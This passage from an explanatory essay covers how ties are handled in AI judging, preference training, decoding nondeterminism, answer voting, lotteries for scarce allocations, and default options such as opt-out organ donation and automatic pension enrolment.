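The convention prevents a judge's preference for one slot from deciding the match. But a tie may then mean either that the answers are equally good or that the judge is too biased to recognise the better one. The convention also pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose a model wins 80% of the matches that have a consistent winner. With a judge that gives a consistent winner in 90% of matches, the model's score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 77%. With a judge that does so in only 40%, it is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 ×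 0.5 = 62%. The model looks much weaker with the second judge, although both judges prefer it equally often when they give a consistent winner. Gondara and colleagues therefore compare scores only within each judge.

Other rules can produce a winner from the same two verdicts. To measure agreement between their judges, Zarei and colleagues added up the strength of each judge's preference over both orders. If a judge prefers X by 3 points when X comes first and Y by 1 point when Y comes first, X wins by 2 points. The other convention would record a tie, because the first slot won both times.

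### Dropped and forced ties in training data

Developers also use comparisons to train models. A *preference dataset* contains pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Developers can use it to train a *reward model*, whose scores for responses guide the training of another model. Alternatively, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The standard versions of both methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which doesn't allow ties.

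Many developers therefore drop close pairs. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs of similar responses, and Qwen2, whose developers kept only the best and worst of several responses to each prompt.

Chen and colleagues tested how training on tied pairs affects a model. In one of their translation tasks, a model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation marked as the winner, made the trained model worse, which supports the common practice of leaving ties out. But versions of DPO based on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models could learn from the same ties without this loss, and the resulting models stayed closer to the original model.

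The model trained only on clear pairs also had strong preferences on new tied pairs. Although the measure scored the two translations almost equally, the model usually gave one a nearly 100% probability of being better. Under a test based on the Rao-Kupper model, it recognised 33.1% of tied pairs as ties, compared with 71.7% for the version trained with ties. Reward models can have the same problem. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that the ordinary Bradley-Terry method often gives tied videos clearly different scores, and uses a version with ties to keep those scores close.

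Other datasets force annotators to choose. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what this does to a reward model. They assume that people's real judgements follow the Rao-Kupper model and that people choose randomly when they see no difference. The forced data then show response 1 winning with the probability

P(1 wins) + ½ P(tie)

This is the leaderboard's half-win rule again, and it makes preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose the true difference in reward is 1 and *ν* is 5. An annotator who may answer "equal" prefers the better response 35% of the time, prefers the worse one 7% of the time and calls a tie 58% of the time. Forcing a choice splits the ties evenly, so the better response wins 64% of the time and the worse one 36%. From these rates, a Bradley-Terry model would give a reward difference of ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58.

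The error never exceeds ln((1 + *ν*²) / 2*ν*), which is about 0.96 for *ν* = 5, and it does not reverse which response scores higher. But training also depends on the size of the difference between scores. The result assumes that people break ties at random. An AI judge with a position bias would instead break ties by the order of the responses, so its choices would not be random unless the pipeline randomised that order.

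Liu and colleagues also tested a correction for this error on a dataset without ties. It raised the accuracy of a small model's predicted preferences from 53.3% to 60.4%. Excluding ties, a larger model trained with the correction beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 55.8% of comparisons according to one AI judge and 53.7% according to another.

In another experiment, AI models labelled the ties, because few human datasets include them. One model labelled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and another labelled 3,553. Because so few ties would have had little effect in training on the whole dataset, the researchers increased the share of ties. The advantage of the method with ties grew as that share rose. It is therefore uncertain how much the method would help on ordinary data with ties labelled by people.

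### A test with several right answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of how reward models handle equally good answers. Its "Ties" section has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both clearly above a wrong answer.

The score combines two requirements. Every correct answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" 5 and 2 points, and the wrong answer "brown" 1 point. These scores meet the first requirement but not the second, because the 3-point gap between "red" and "green" is larger than the 1-point gap between "green" and "brown". Training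 with them would teach a model to answer "red" more strongly than to avoid "brown".

Among the 21 leading models the paper lists, scores on this section ranged from 67.2 to 90.6 out of 100. The model with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2, so the best model overall is not necessarily the best at handling ties.

Each question in the rest of the benchmark has one correct answer among four, and ties can occur there too. Malik and colleagues found that language models asked to rate answers from 1 to 10 often gave several the same rating. In a tie, the model receives its expected score under a random tie-break. For example, it gets half a point if the correct answer shares the top rating with one other.

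Later users of the benchmark do not always keep its section on ties. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of methods for judging responses, excludes that section because it does not fit the study's evaluation setting, which leaves 1,763 of the 1,865 cases.

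## Ties settled by chance: sampling, rounding and lotteries

A random draw can settle a tie without favouring any option, and many machine learning pipelines contain draws that nobody added for this purpose. Language models sample their words at random, rounding errors vary with the load on a server, and training produces one of many possible models. Chance can therefore decide between options that the model scores almost equally. Users see an ordinary answer with no sign of a draw, unlike applicants in a lottery that an institution announces in advance.

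### How a language model draws its next word

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i*, its probability is:

P(*i*) = *e*<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*</sup>

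*T* is the *temperature*, a setting the developer chooses. A low temperature stretches the gaps between scores, so the most likely token is picked more often. A high temperature shrinks the gaps and spreads the probability over more tokens.

Suppose the company with one interview slot asks a language model to name an applicant, and only "Amara" and "Bilal" are plausible. The table shows how often the model writes "Amara" when the names are exactly tied, when Amara leads 52% to 48% at temperature 1, and when Amara leads 95% to 5%.

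| Temperature | Exact tie | Near-tie | Clear lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 51% | 81% |
| 1 | 50% | 52% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 54% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 69% | Almost 100% |

When one option has a clear lead, sampling at a moderate temperature rarely changes the result. A near-tie stays close to a coin flip until the temperature is very low, and options in an exact tie have equal chances at any temperature above zero. The recruiter sees only the chosen name, not whether it had a 95% or a 52% chance of being chosen.

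### Why temperature zero does not remove chance

The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of 0, so software instead picks the token with the highest score, a method known as *greedy decoding*. This is the argmax function again, applied to the whole vocabulary, so index order settles an exact tie. The same prompt should then always produce the same answer.

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt. The research company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a standard installation of vLLM, a program for running language models, and received 80 different answers, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's community forum.

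The differences come from rounding. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in the 16-bit format BF16. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can store only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078, so the order of addition matters:

- 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

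A language model's scores come from huge numbers of such sums. The graphics processor (GPU) that computes them splits long sums into parts, and a different split can change the last digits of a score.

Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes from one run to the next. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes this explanation because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time. The lab instead attributes the changes to *batch size*, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software splits sums differently for small and large batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. If Amara and Bilal are nearly tied, that number can determine who gets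 the interview.

The lab fixes this by adding numbers in the same order for every batch size, and with this change all 1,000 requests produced the same answer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, another program for running language models. Such a mode can be slower. It makes the choice between Amara and Bilal repeatable without providing a reason for that choice.

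### One model on twelve set-ups

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these rounding differences affect test results. They ran four models on the same questions with greedy decoding, using 12 set-ups that combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of maths problems. The first two models are *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

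| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15 in the first row is a standard deviation, so the best and worst of the 12 results must be at least 17 points apart. However, AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. The same model's accuracy varied far less on the 500 problems of MATH500.

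Reasoning models are more sensitive because their answers are thousands of tokens long and contain more near-ties, and each token influences everything after it. In one case, two set-ups produced identical text up to one word. The first set-up then gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it continued with "have" and arrived at a different answer.

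The 32-bit format FP32 removed nearly all of this variation, but it needs more memory and time. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32. For researchers who can do many runs, they recommend sampling at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars. Chance still affects the results, but the error bars show readers how much.

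### The same machine with two number formats

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) kept the GPU, model and prompt the same and changed only the number format. Repeated runs in the same format produced identical text, but between 49% and 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task, produced different text in BF16 and FP16.

The condition for a reversal is simple. Let *z<sub>A</sub>* and *z<sub>B</sub>* be the scores of the leading token and a rival in one format, and let *d<sub>A</sub>* and *d<sub>B</sub>* be the changes in these scores when the format changes. The rival overtakes the leader if:

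*d<sub>B</sub>* − *d<sub>A</sub>* > *z<sub>A</sub>* − *z<sub>B</sub>*

Suppose "Amara" leads "Bilal" by 0.02, and the new format lowers the score of "Amara" by 0.01 and raises that of "Bilal" by 0.02. "Bilal" now wins by 0.01. In TinyLlama, a small model that the researchers studied closely, a typical score changed by about 0.026. Changes of this size can reverse a lead of 0.02 but not a lead of 5.

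TinyLlama's answers to 59 of 100 mathematics problems differed between BF16 and FP16. In 30 of the 59, the two texts first diverged where the top two tokens had exactly equal scores in BF16. A fixed tie-break rule had therefore chosen the BF16 token, while FP16's finer values could separate the two scores.

Du and colleagues tried using the same tie-break rule for both formats, rounding all scores to multiples of 0.001 and giving ties to the token with the lower number. This had no effect, because the formats' scores usually differed by more than 0.001. Recalculating the model's final layer in FP32 only when the top two scores were less than 0.001 apart, which happened at about 1% of steps, raised the number of identical answers from 41 to 63 out of 100. The benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more.

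Different text can still produce the same result. Only 26.2% of the programs Qwen2.5-3B wrote were identical in BF16 and FP16, but 97.6% had the same outcome when run. On 100 mathematics problems, the same model solved 9 only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. Its overall accuracy was 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16, so comparing only the totals would have missed 19 changed outcomes. The researchers tested this model without its usual chat format, which may have lowered its accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B, tested with its usual chat format, solved 66% of its problems, and its answers changed between right and wrong on only 2%.

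### Tied votes among sampled answers

Developers can make a result depend less on any single draw by asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. This method, called *self-consistency*, can produce tied votes, most often when the model is equally likely to give either of two answers. In that case, eight samples split evenly 27% of the time, and 16 samples 20% of the time. If the model gives one of the two answers 70% of the time, 16 samples split evenly only 5% of the time.

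Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, discuss three responses to a tie. The software can report that there is no consensus, ask the model again until one answer leads, or pick one of the tied answers at random. They consider the random pick only slightly worse than asking again.

How much asking the model again differs from picking at random depends on the question. Suppose a model gives the right answer 50% of the time, one wrong answer 30% of the time and other answers 20% of the time. If the right answer and the common wrong one are tied, the next vote for either has a 62.5% chance of going to the right one (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3)), compared with 50% for a random pick. If the wrong answer is the more likely one, asking again does worse than a random pick.

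Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues prove that, with enough samples from a model, voting almost always picks the correct answer if it is likelier than the most common wrong one, and almost always picks a wrong answer if the correct answer is less likely. Taking more samples makes ties disappear, but it also makes the vote repeat the model's systematic mistakes more reliably.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about long videos, reports that its software broke tied votes by choosing the tied answer that had appeared first. A model produced 16 answers to each of 1,837 questions, and the vote was tied on 49 questions, or 2.7%. An alphabetical rule would have chosen differently on 26 of the 49.

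Choosing the tied answer that comes first in the list works like a fair draw here. The samples are independent, so two answers with the same number of votes are equally likely to have come first. The study's data fit this reasoning, since the rule changed option A's share of votes by less than 0.6 percentage points on every benchmark compared with a random tie-break. The reasoning assumes that the software numbers the samples before it runs them. If it numbered them as they finished, shorter answers would tend to come first and would win more ties.

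The study's main comparisons used only eight samples per question, and 6.3% of votes on those questions were tied. A weak second model chose worse answers than the majority vote did, whether ties went to the first answer, the alphabetically first or the alphabetically last. But on one benchmark, the gap varied by 1.2 points depending on the tie rule, so the researchers don't rank models by smaller differences.

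### Alphabetical order against 300 arbitrary rules

Ties were far more common in *Diverse by Reasoning*, in which Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) combined language models into committees to predict future events. One of their benchmarks, FutureX-Past, has four difficulty levels. Level 1 has yes/no questions, level 2 requires a set of answers, and levels 3 and 4 require ranked lists. Ties became more common with each level. They occurred in 22.3% of decisions on the yes/no questions and 55.9% on the sets, and in 76.6% and 80.6% on the two levels with ranked lists.

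Much of this increase comes from the voting method. Two models rarely give exactly the same ranked list, so the software chooses the list most similar, on average, to the others instead of counting identical answers. With only two lists, this always produces a tie, because each is equally similar to the other. A committee of two models left 72 of 100 questions to the tie-break, and its score varied by 0.209 (on a scale from 0 to 1) depending on the tie-break rule.

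The researchers broke ties alphabetically in their main experiments. Their best committee of three models scored 0.302, slightly above the 0.296 for a vote of all 25 models. But 32 of the committee's 100 decisions involved a tie, and changing the tie-break rule could move its score by 0.052, far more than its 0.006 lead. The rule could therefore determine whether the small committee beat the large one on this benchmark.

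They then looked for a better rule, using six larger committees that voted in two stages. They compared each rule with the expected score if every tie went to a random candidate. Alphabetical order scored below this baseline for all six committees, by 0.022 on average. Reverse alphabetical order scored 0.010 above it. The best combination of rules, which passed tied answers on to the second stage and settled the remaining ties in reverse alphabetical order, scored 0.019 above it.

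A fixed rule can beat random choice by luck, because the answers it favours may happen to be better than average on these particular questions. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers created 300 arbitrary rules. Each used a hash to give every answer a number unrelated to its quality, and settled ties by that number. Compared with random choice, 90% of these rules scored between −0.046 and +0.040, and the highest score was +0.080. About 19% did at least as well as the best combination the researchers had designed. The poor result for alphabetical order was also well within the range of scores from these arbitrary rules.

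Three of the designed combinations beat random choice for all six committees, but so did 10% of the arbitrary rules. If the committees were independent, a useless rule would do this only 1.6% of the time (1 in 64). The rate was higher because the committees answered the same questions and shared many members, so a rule that was lucky for one was often lucky for the others.

Chetlapalli and colleagues conclude that random choice is the best default, because it favours no answer and its expected score can be calculated exactly. Their experiment doesn't rule out a better rule. With 100 questions, a rule would have needed a gain of roughly 0.04 to be distinguishable from chance. The rules the researchers tested relied on spelling, vote counts and the make-up of the committee, not on the models' confidence in their answers.

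### Training as a draw among models

Chance can also enter during training, which usually involves random choices such as the model's starting values and the order of the examples. These choices depend on a *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator, and a different seed produces a somewhat different model. The two models may be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. If each is wrong about 10 of 100 applicants, they can disagree about as many as 20. Researchers call such disagreement between equally accurate models *predictive multiplicity*. A company that trains one model and uses it has in effect picked it at random, and that pick decides the outcome for everyone on whom the possible models disagree.

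Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how many people this affects. They drew many random samples from the same dataset and trained a model on each, which varied the training data rather than the seed alone. When they trained 100 models to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, all the models gave the same prediction for one person but split evenly for another, so picking a model at random would give the second person either prediction with equal chance.

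Their measure, *self-consistency*, shares its name with the voting method but means something else. It is the probability that two randomly chosen models agree about a person. If *B*<sub>1</sub> of *B* models predict yes and *B*<sub>0</sub> predict no, then:

Self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*<sub>0</sub>*B*<sub>1</sub> / (*B*(*B* − 1))

Self-consistency is 1 if all models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, a common type of model, on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. Self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half of the people in the test and close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter.

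A majority vote of the 101 models always gives an answer because 101 is odd. But a vote of 51 to 50 is very weak evidence about the person, and a few different training examples could reverse it. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the group abstain when self-consistency is below a threshold. At their threshold of 0.75, at least 87 of the 101 models have to agree.

On Old Adult, a dataset for predicting people's incomes, a single random forest misclassified about 17% of people on average. The group of models misclassified about 8% of the people for whom it gave an answer and would have misclassified close to 40% of the rest, so most of the answers it withheld were little better than guesses. But the method abstained more often for men than for women, and it would have abstained for about half of the people in COMPAS. A variant that first combined the models into more stable groups abstained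 less often, but its error rate on Old Adult was 14%.

### One arbitrary rule across many employers

If the company's software breaks a tie alphabetically, Amara gets the interview and Bilal loses one opportunity. If they both apply to ten employers that use the same software, Amara gets ten interviews and Bilal gets none. If each employer flipped its own coin instead, Bilal would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting none. The employers fill the same number of slots with equally good applicants either way, but the shared rule puts the entire loss on one person.

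The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman centred a 2022 argument on this repetition. In their view, a single employer's arbitrary rule doesn't in itself wrong an applicant. An employer who selects people by a pointless criterion pursues its own interests badly, but it owes applicants no general duty to pursue those interests well. Rejecting someone because of race is wrong for a different reason.

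The moral problem arises when many employers rely on the same system, because it can then shut a person out of much of the job market. Such a serious harm needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule can't provide one. An accurate rule offers some justification, although it too can exclude the same people everywhere. Creel and Hellman therefore want to make decisions less uniform, rather than make each one less arbitrary.

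Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build on this argument. They note that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies bought hiring tools from HireVue. These companies may not all reject the same people, because each may use its own version, but even customised versions can make related mistakes. They measure the problem by the *systemic exclusion rate*, the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects.

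An undisclosed random seed doesn't solve this problem. The seed affects which model training produces, but that model then gives the same people the same results until someone replaces it. Even a fair draw can fail if employers share it. If the software gave each applicant a fixed random number based on their name and every employer used it to settle ties, Bilal could lose all ten interviews again. The employers' draws have to be independent to spread the losses.

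### The case for a declared lottery

Jain and colleagues start from the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. A person has a *claim* to a good if they are owed it for reasons of fairness, for example because of need or merit. When there isn't enough for everyone, some claims go unmet. Broome argues that a chance of winning partly satisfies a claim, and that even a slightly weaker claim deserves some chance. A fair procedure therefore meets two conditions:

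- People with stronger claims have a better chance.
- Nobody with a claim has a chance of zero.

Choosing the highest score fails the second condition, and a lottery with equal chances for all fails the first. A lottery that gives each applicant a chance in proportion to their claim meets both. If the scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 measured the three applicants' claims, Amara and Bilal would each have a 41% chance of the interview, and Chen would have an 18% chance.

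The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that such a lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. If one person needs a medicine to survive and another needs it to save a finger, the second person should have no chance of winning it. Jain and colleagues respond with a *partial lottery*, which gives some places to those with the strongest claims and draws lots only near the cutoff.

Research grants make a useful example. Suppose a funder receives 40 proposals, can pay for ten, and has reviewers' scores for all of them. One version of the partial lottery would work as follows:

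1. Rank the proposals by score and fund the top five.
2. Put the next ten proposals, in places 6 to 15, into a pool.
3. Draw a proposal from the pool, with chances in proportion to the scores.
4. Remove the winner and repeat until five have won.
5. Reject the remaining proposals.

Without the lottery, the proposal in tenth place is certain of a grant and the one in eleventh place has no chance, although the reviewers may barely be able to tell them apart. With the lottery, each has a chance of about one half. But the funder still has to decide where the block of near-ties ends. The proposal in fifteenth place is in the pool and the one in sixteenth is not, and these two may also be nearly tied.

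A declared lottery makes this decision visible. The funder can publish the pool size and the odds before the draw, and record the random numbers so that others can check the result. Applicants who lose then know that they came close. When a server's rounding errors or an undisclosed seed breaks the tie, applicants can't find out that there was a draw or what their chances were.

### What a lottery costs

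The main objection is that a lottery sometimes passes over better candidates. Suppose the proposals in places 6 to 10 each have a 60% chance of producing useful results, and those in places 11 to 15 have a 56% chance. Funding places 6 to 10 gives an average of 3 successes, while drawing five at random from all ten gives about 2.9. The loss grows with the differences in quality between the proposals, and there is none if they are exactly tied.

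Jain and colleagues used Swiss data about 78,294 unemployed people to test how much a lottery worsens selection. They imagined a programme with places for a quarter of the people in the test, meant for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When the places went to the people with the highest predictions, an average of 63.3% of those selected really were unemployed for that long. A partial lottery like the funder's, with half the places drawn by lot, lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points.

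A second kind of lottery was only for people on whom models disagreed. The researchers trained 11 models on different samples of the data. People whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter received a place. Those whom only some models ranked there entered a lottery, with chances proportional to the number of models that did so. The next table compares this method with using no lottery and with a lottery around the cutoff that allocated the same number of places by chance.

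| Type of model | Places drawn by lot | Success, no lottery | Success, lottery based on disagreement | Success, lottery around cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

With the random forest, the programme could allocate almost a third of its places by lottery and lose only 0.2 percentage points. Jain and colleagues argue that this loss may not be real, since the predictions are too uncertain to show who has the stronger claim. The decision tree's predictions were so unstable that nearly three quarters of places went into the lottery, and the loss was 1.4 points.

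The benefit is harder to establish. In a simulation with at least three decision-makers, a partial lottery reduced the systemic exclusion rate by more than 20% while lowering expected success by 2%. But the simulated decision-makers all saw almost the same scores, which makes exclusion especially likely without a lottery. A lottery would reduce exclusion less among employers who already judge applicants in different ways.

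Lotteries also face objections unrelated to cost. Rejected applicants may feel that they deserve a reason, and they learn nothing about their work from being told they lost a draw. But if the reviewers couldn't separate two proposals, any more specific reason would be false. Broome's view that giving someone a chance partly satisfies their claim is also disputable, because the losers still receive nothing. A funder that rejects this view can still use a lottery for exact ties, where it has no better option, but has less reason to include proposals with clearly lower scores.

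Jain and colleagues argue that the variation already present in human decisions is no substitute for added randomness, because people's inconsistency doesn't distribute chances according to claims, and social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on the same groups.

They reject lotteries altogether for criminal trials because defendants don't compete for a limited number of acquittals, and each is entitled to a judgment on the facts of their own case. If a prediction about a defendant depends on which training sample the model happened to receive, a declared lottery would formalize that arbitrariness without removing it.

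## Default options in people, AI agents and software

A default option takes effect when nobody does anything, unlike a lottery, which settles a tie only if someone holds a draw. In the interview example, Chen got the slot because the model returned "no decision" and a company rule covered that case. Governments use defaults for citizens who never return a form, and online shops use them for customers who leave a preselected product in the basket. Programmers write them for missing values and unreadable answers.

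### Silence as consent to organ donation

In 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared two rules for organ donation after death. Under an *opt-in* rule, people are donors only if they register. Under an *opt-out* rule, also called presumed consent, everyone is a donor unless they register an objection.

In an online experiment, 161 people imagined that they had just moved to a new state. One group was told that residents were not organ donors by default (opt-in), a second was told that they were (opt-out), and a third had to choose without a default. Changing the default took one mouse click. In the opt-in group, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% in the opt-out group and 79% in the group without a default. Most people were willing to donate when they had to decide, and the opt-in default reduced the number of donors.

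The gap between countries was even larger. Johnson and Goldstein calculated each country's *effective consent rate*, the share of people who registered as donors under opt-in or did not object under opt-out. It ranged from 4% to 28% in four opt-in countries and from 86% to almost 100% in seven opt-out countries.

Part of this gap comes from how the two rules count people who don't respond. Suppose 15% of a country's people register as donors, 2% register an objection and 83% never respond. The effective consent rate is 15% under opt-in and 98% under opt-out, even if nobody's opinion changes. In terms of the two functions, 83% of people returned "no decision", and the law was the *g* that supplied an outcome for them. Getting people to respond can be hard. When the Netherlands created a donor registry in 1998, it sent more than 12 million letters to a population of 15.8 million, and the effective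 consent rate did not change.

Consent on paper does not guarantee a transplant. Families may object, doctors may hesitate to rely on a default, and there may be no suitable recipient. Johnson and Goldstein also compared actual donations from 1991 to 2001, adjusting for differences in transplant infrastructure, education and religion. They estimated 14.1 deceased donors per million people under opt-in and 16.4 under opt-out, an increase of 16%. An earlier analysis of 1999 data, which covered more of Eastern Europe, found a larger difference, 10.8 versus 16.9. Both differences are far smaller than the gap in effective consent. A field review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), describes presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health services that recover and transplant organs.

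Countries with different laws may also differ in ways that such comparisons miss, so following countries that change their law gives better evidence. In *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025) studied six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 and 18 that kept opt-in. Their *difference-in-differences* method compares the change in donor rates after a switch with the change over the same period in countries that did not switch. The table shows the estimated effect of switching on annual donors per million people.

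| Donors | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deceased | +1.21 | −0.70 to 3.12 |
| Living | −4.59 | −8.63 to −0.55 |
| Total | −3.38 | −8.37 to 1.62 |

The study found no clear average increase in deceased donors, although results ranged from an increase of 5.22 in Argentina to a decrease of 3.25 in England. Living donors, whom the new laws did not cover, fell by 29%. Three of the six countries switched between May 2020 and March 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the pandemic disrupted living donation more in those countries than in the others, the estimated effect of the law would include some of that disruption.

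Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that people are less willing to donate an organ while alive if they believe that an opt-out law has solved the organ shortage. In a survey of 435 people, Austrians (opt-out) were less willing than Germans (opt-in) to give an organ to a friend or stranger, but equally willing to give one to a close family member. The researchers first told participants that 99.5% of Austrians and 36% of Germans were registered donors, so the answers may reflect these figures as much as the laws.

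The number of donors is also an imperfect measure of how many patients benefit. A deceased donor supplies 1.5 to 1.8 usable kidneys on average and a living donor only one, but recipients of a living donor's kidney tend to survive longer.

### Automatic enrolment in pension plans

Many employers offer a retirement plan that employees must sign up for. Under automatic enrolment, employees are in the plan unless they opt out. In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published an influential study of the switch to automatic enrolment. According to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), the study found that employees were 50% more likely to participate when enrolment was the default.

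When a savings plan enrols employees by default, it also sets how much they pay in and where the plan invests the money, unless they choose otherwise. *For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) reports that automatic enrolment brought in many more employees at the companies studied, but at a low savings rate and in a cautious fund. On average, the gain in accumulated wealth from higher participation was roughly offset by the loss from the low savings rate and cautious fund.

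Suppose a company has ten employees. Under opt-in, five save 6% of their pay and five save nothing, for an average of 3%. Under automatic enrolment at 3%, all ten keep the default, and the average is still 3%. Participation has doubled, but total saving hasn't increased. The five who would have saved nothing are better prepared for retirement, and the five who would have saved 6% are worse prepared. Choi and colleagues found more saving under automatic enrolment among those who save least.

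For employees who make no choice, the employer decides whether they join the plan, how much they contribute and which fund they invest in. A study that measures only whether they joined misses the effects of the contribution rate and the fund.

### Effort, endorsement and reference points

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep a default:

- **Effort.** Keeping the default takes no work. Changing it may require a form, a phone call or an unpleasant decision.
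- **Endorsement.** People may read the default as advice from whoever set it.
- **Reference point.** People may treat the default as what they already have. Losses tend to weigh more than gains of the same size, so giving it up feels costly.

People in Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment could change the default with one click, so physical effort cannot explain the whole effect. It may help explain why the gap between countries was larger, since people in those countries had to fill in forms or send letters. But deciding whether to become a donor still takes mental effort, even when changing the default takes only a click.

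Jachimowicz and colleagues examined which of these reasons applied in each study they reviewed. Defaults had larger effects when people were likely to see them as a recommendation or as the status quo. They also had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller ones on environmental choices.

Whether a default is a fair way to settle an open choice depends partly on why people keep it. One employee may keep the employer's default savings rate because they trust its judgement, while another may never have considered the rate because they didn't open the letter. Both appear in the records as members who kept the default.

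### What the dispute over nudges means for defaults

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets from 35 articles, covering 73,675 participants. The average effect of a default was 0.68 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In studies with a yes/no outcome, people chose an option about 27 percentage points more often when they had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in.

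This figure is the difference between two defaults. The analysis excluded comparisons with a forced choice, so the figure does not show how far either default moves people from what they would choose without one. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, opt-in and opt-out were 40 points apart, but opt-out was only 3 points above the group without a default, while opt-in was 37 points below it.

The results also varied widely. Of the 58 effects, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were negative. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance in sampling participants, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of a new default.

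*Publication bias* could make the average too high. It occurs when journals publish studies with clear effects and researchers leave the others unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of it by checking whether small and large studies gave similar results. One test suggested that eight studies with large effects were missing, and filling them in raised the average to 0.80. Another found no significant asymmetry. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution because such tests are unreliable when results vary so much.

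A broader dispute followed in 2022 over *nudges*, changes in how options appear that steer people without forbidding anything or changing costs much. Defaults, reminders and clearer labels are all nudges. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data, correcting for publication bias, and the average fell to 0.04. They added that some nudges might still work, because the effects varied so much.

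The average effect of 0.04 across all nudges combines defaults with reminders and labels, which work only if someone notices them and acts, so it does not give the effect of defaults alone. The earlier tests for defaults alone are too weak to rule out publication bias. Even so, a default directly affects the records without persuading anyone, because it assigns an outcome to everyone who does not respond, including people who never read the form. How many people that is, and whether the final result improves, depends on the case, as the evidence on transplants and pension savings shows.

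### A game in which accepting the default usually paid

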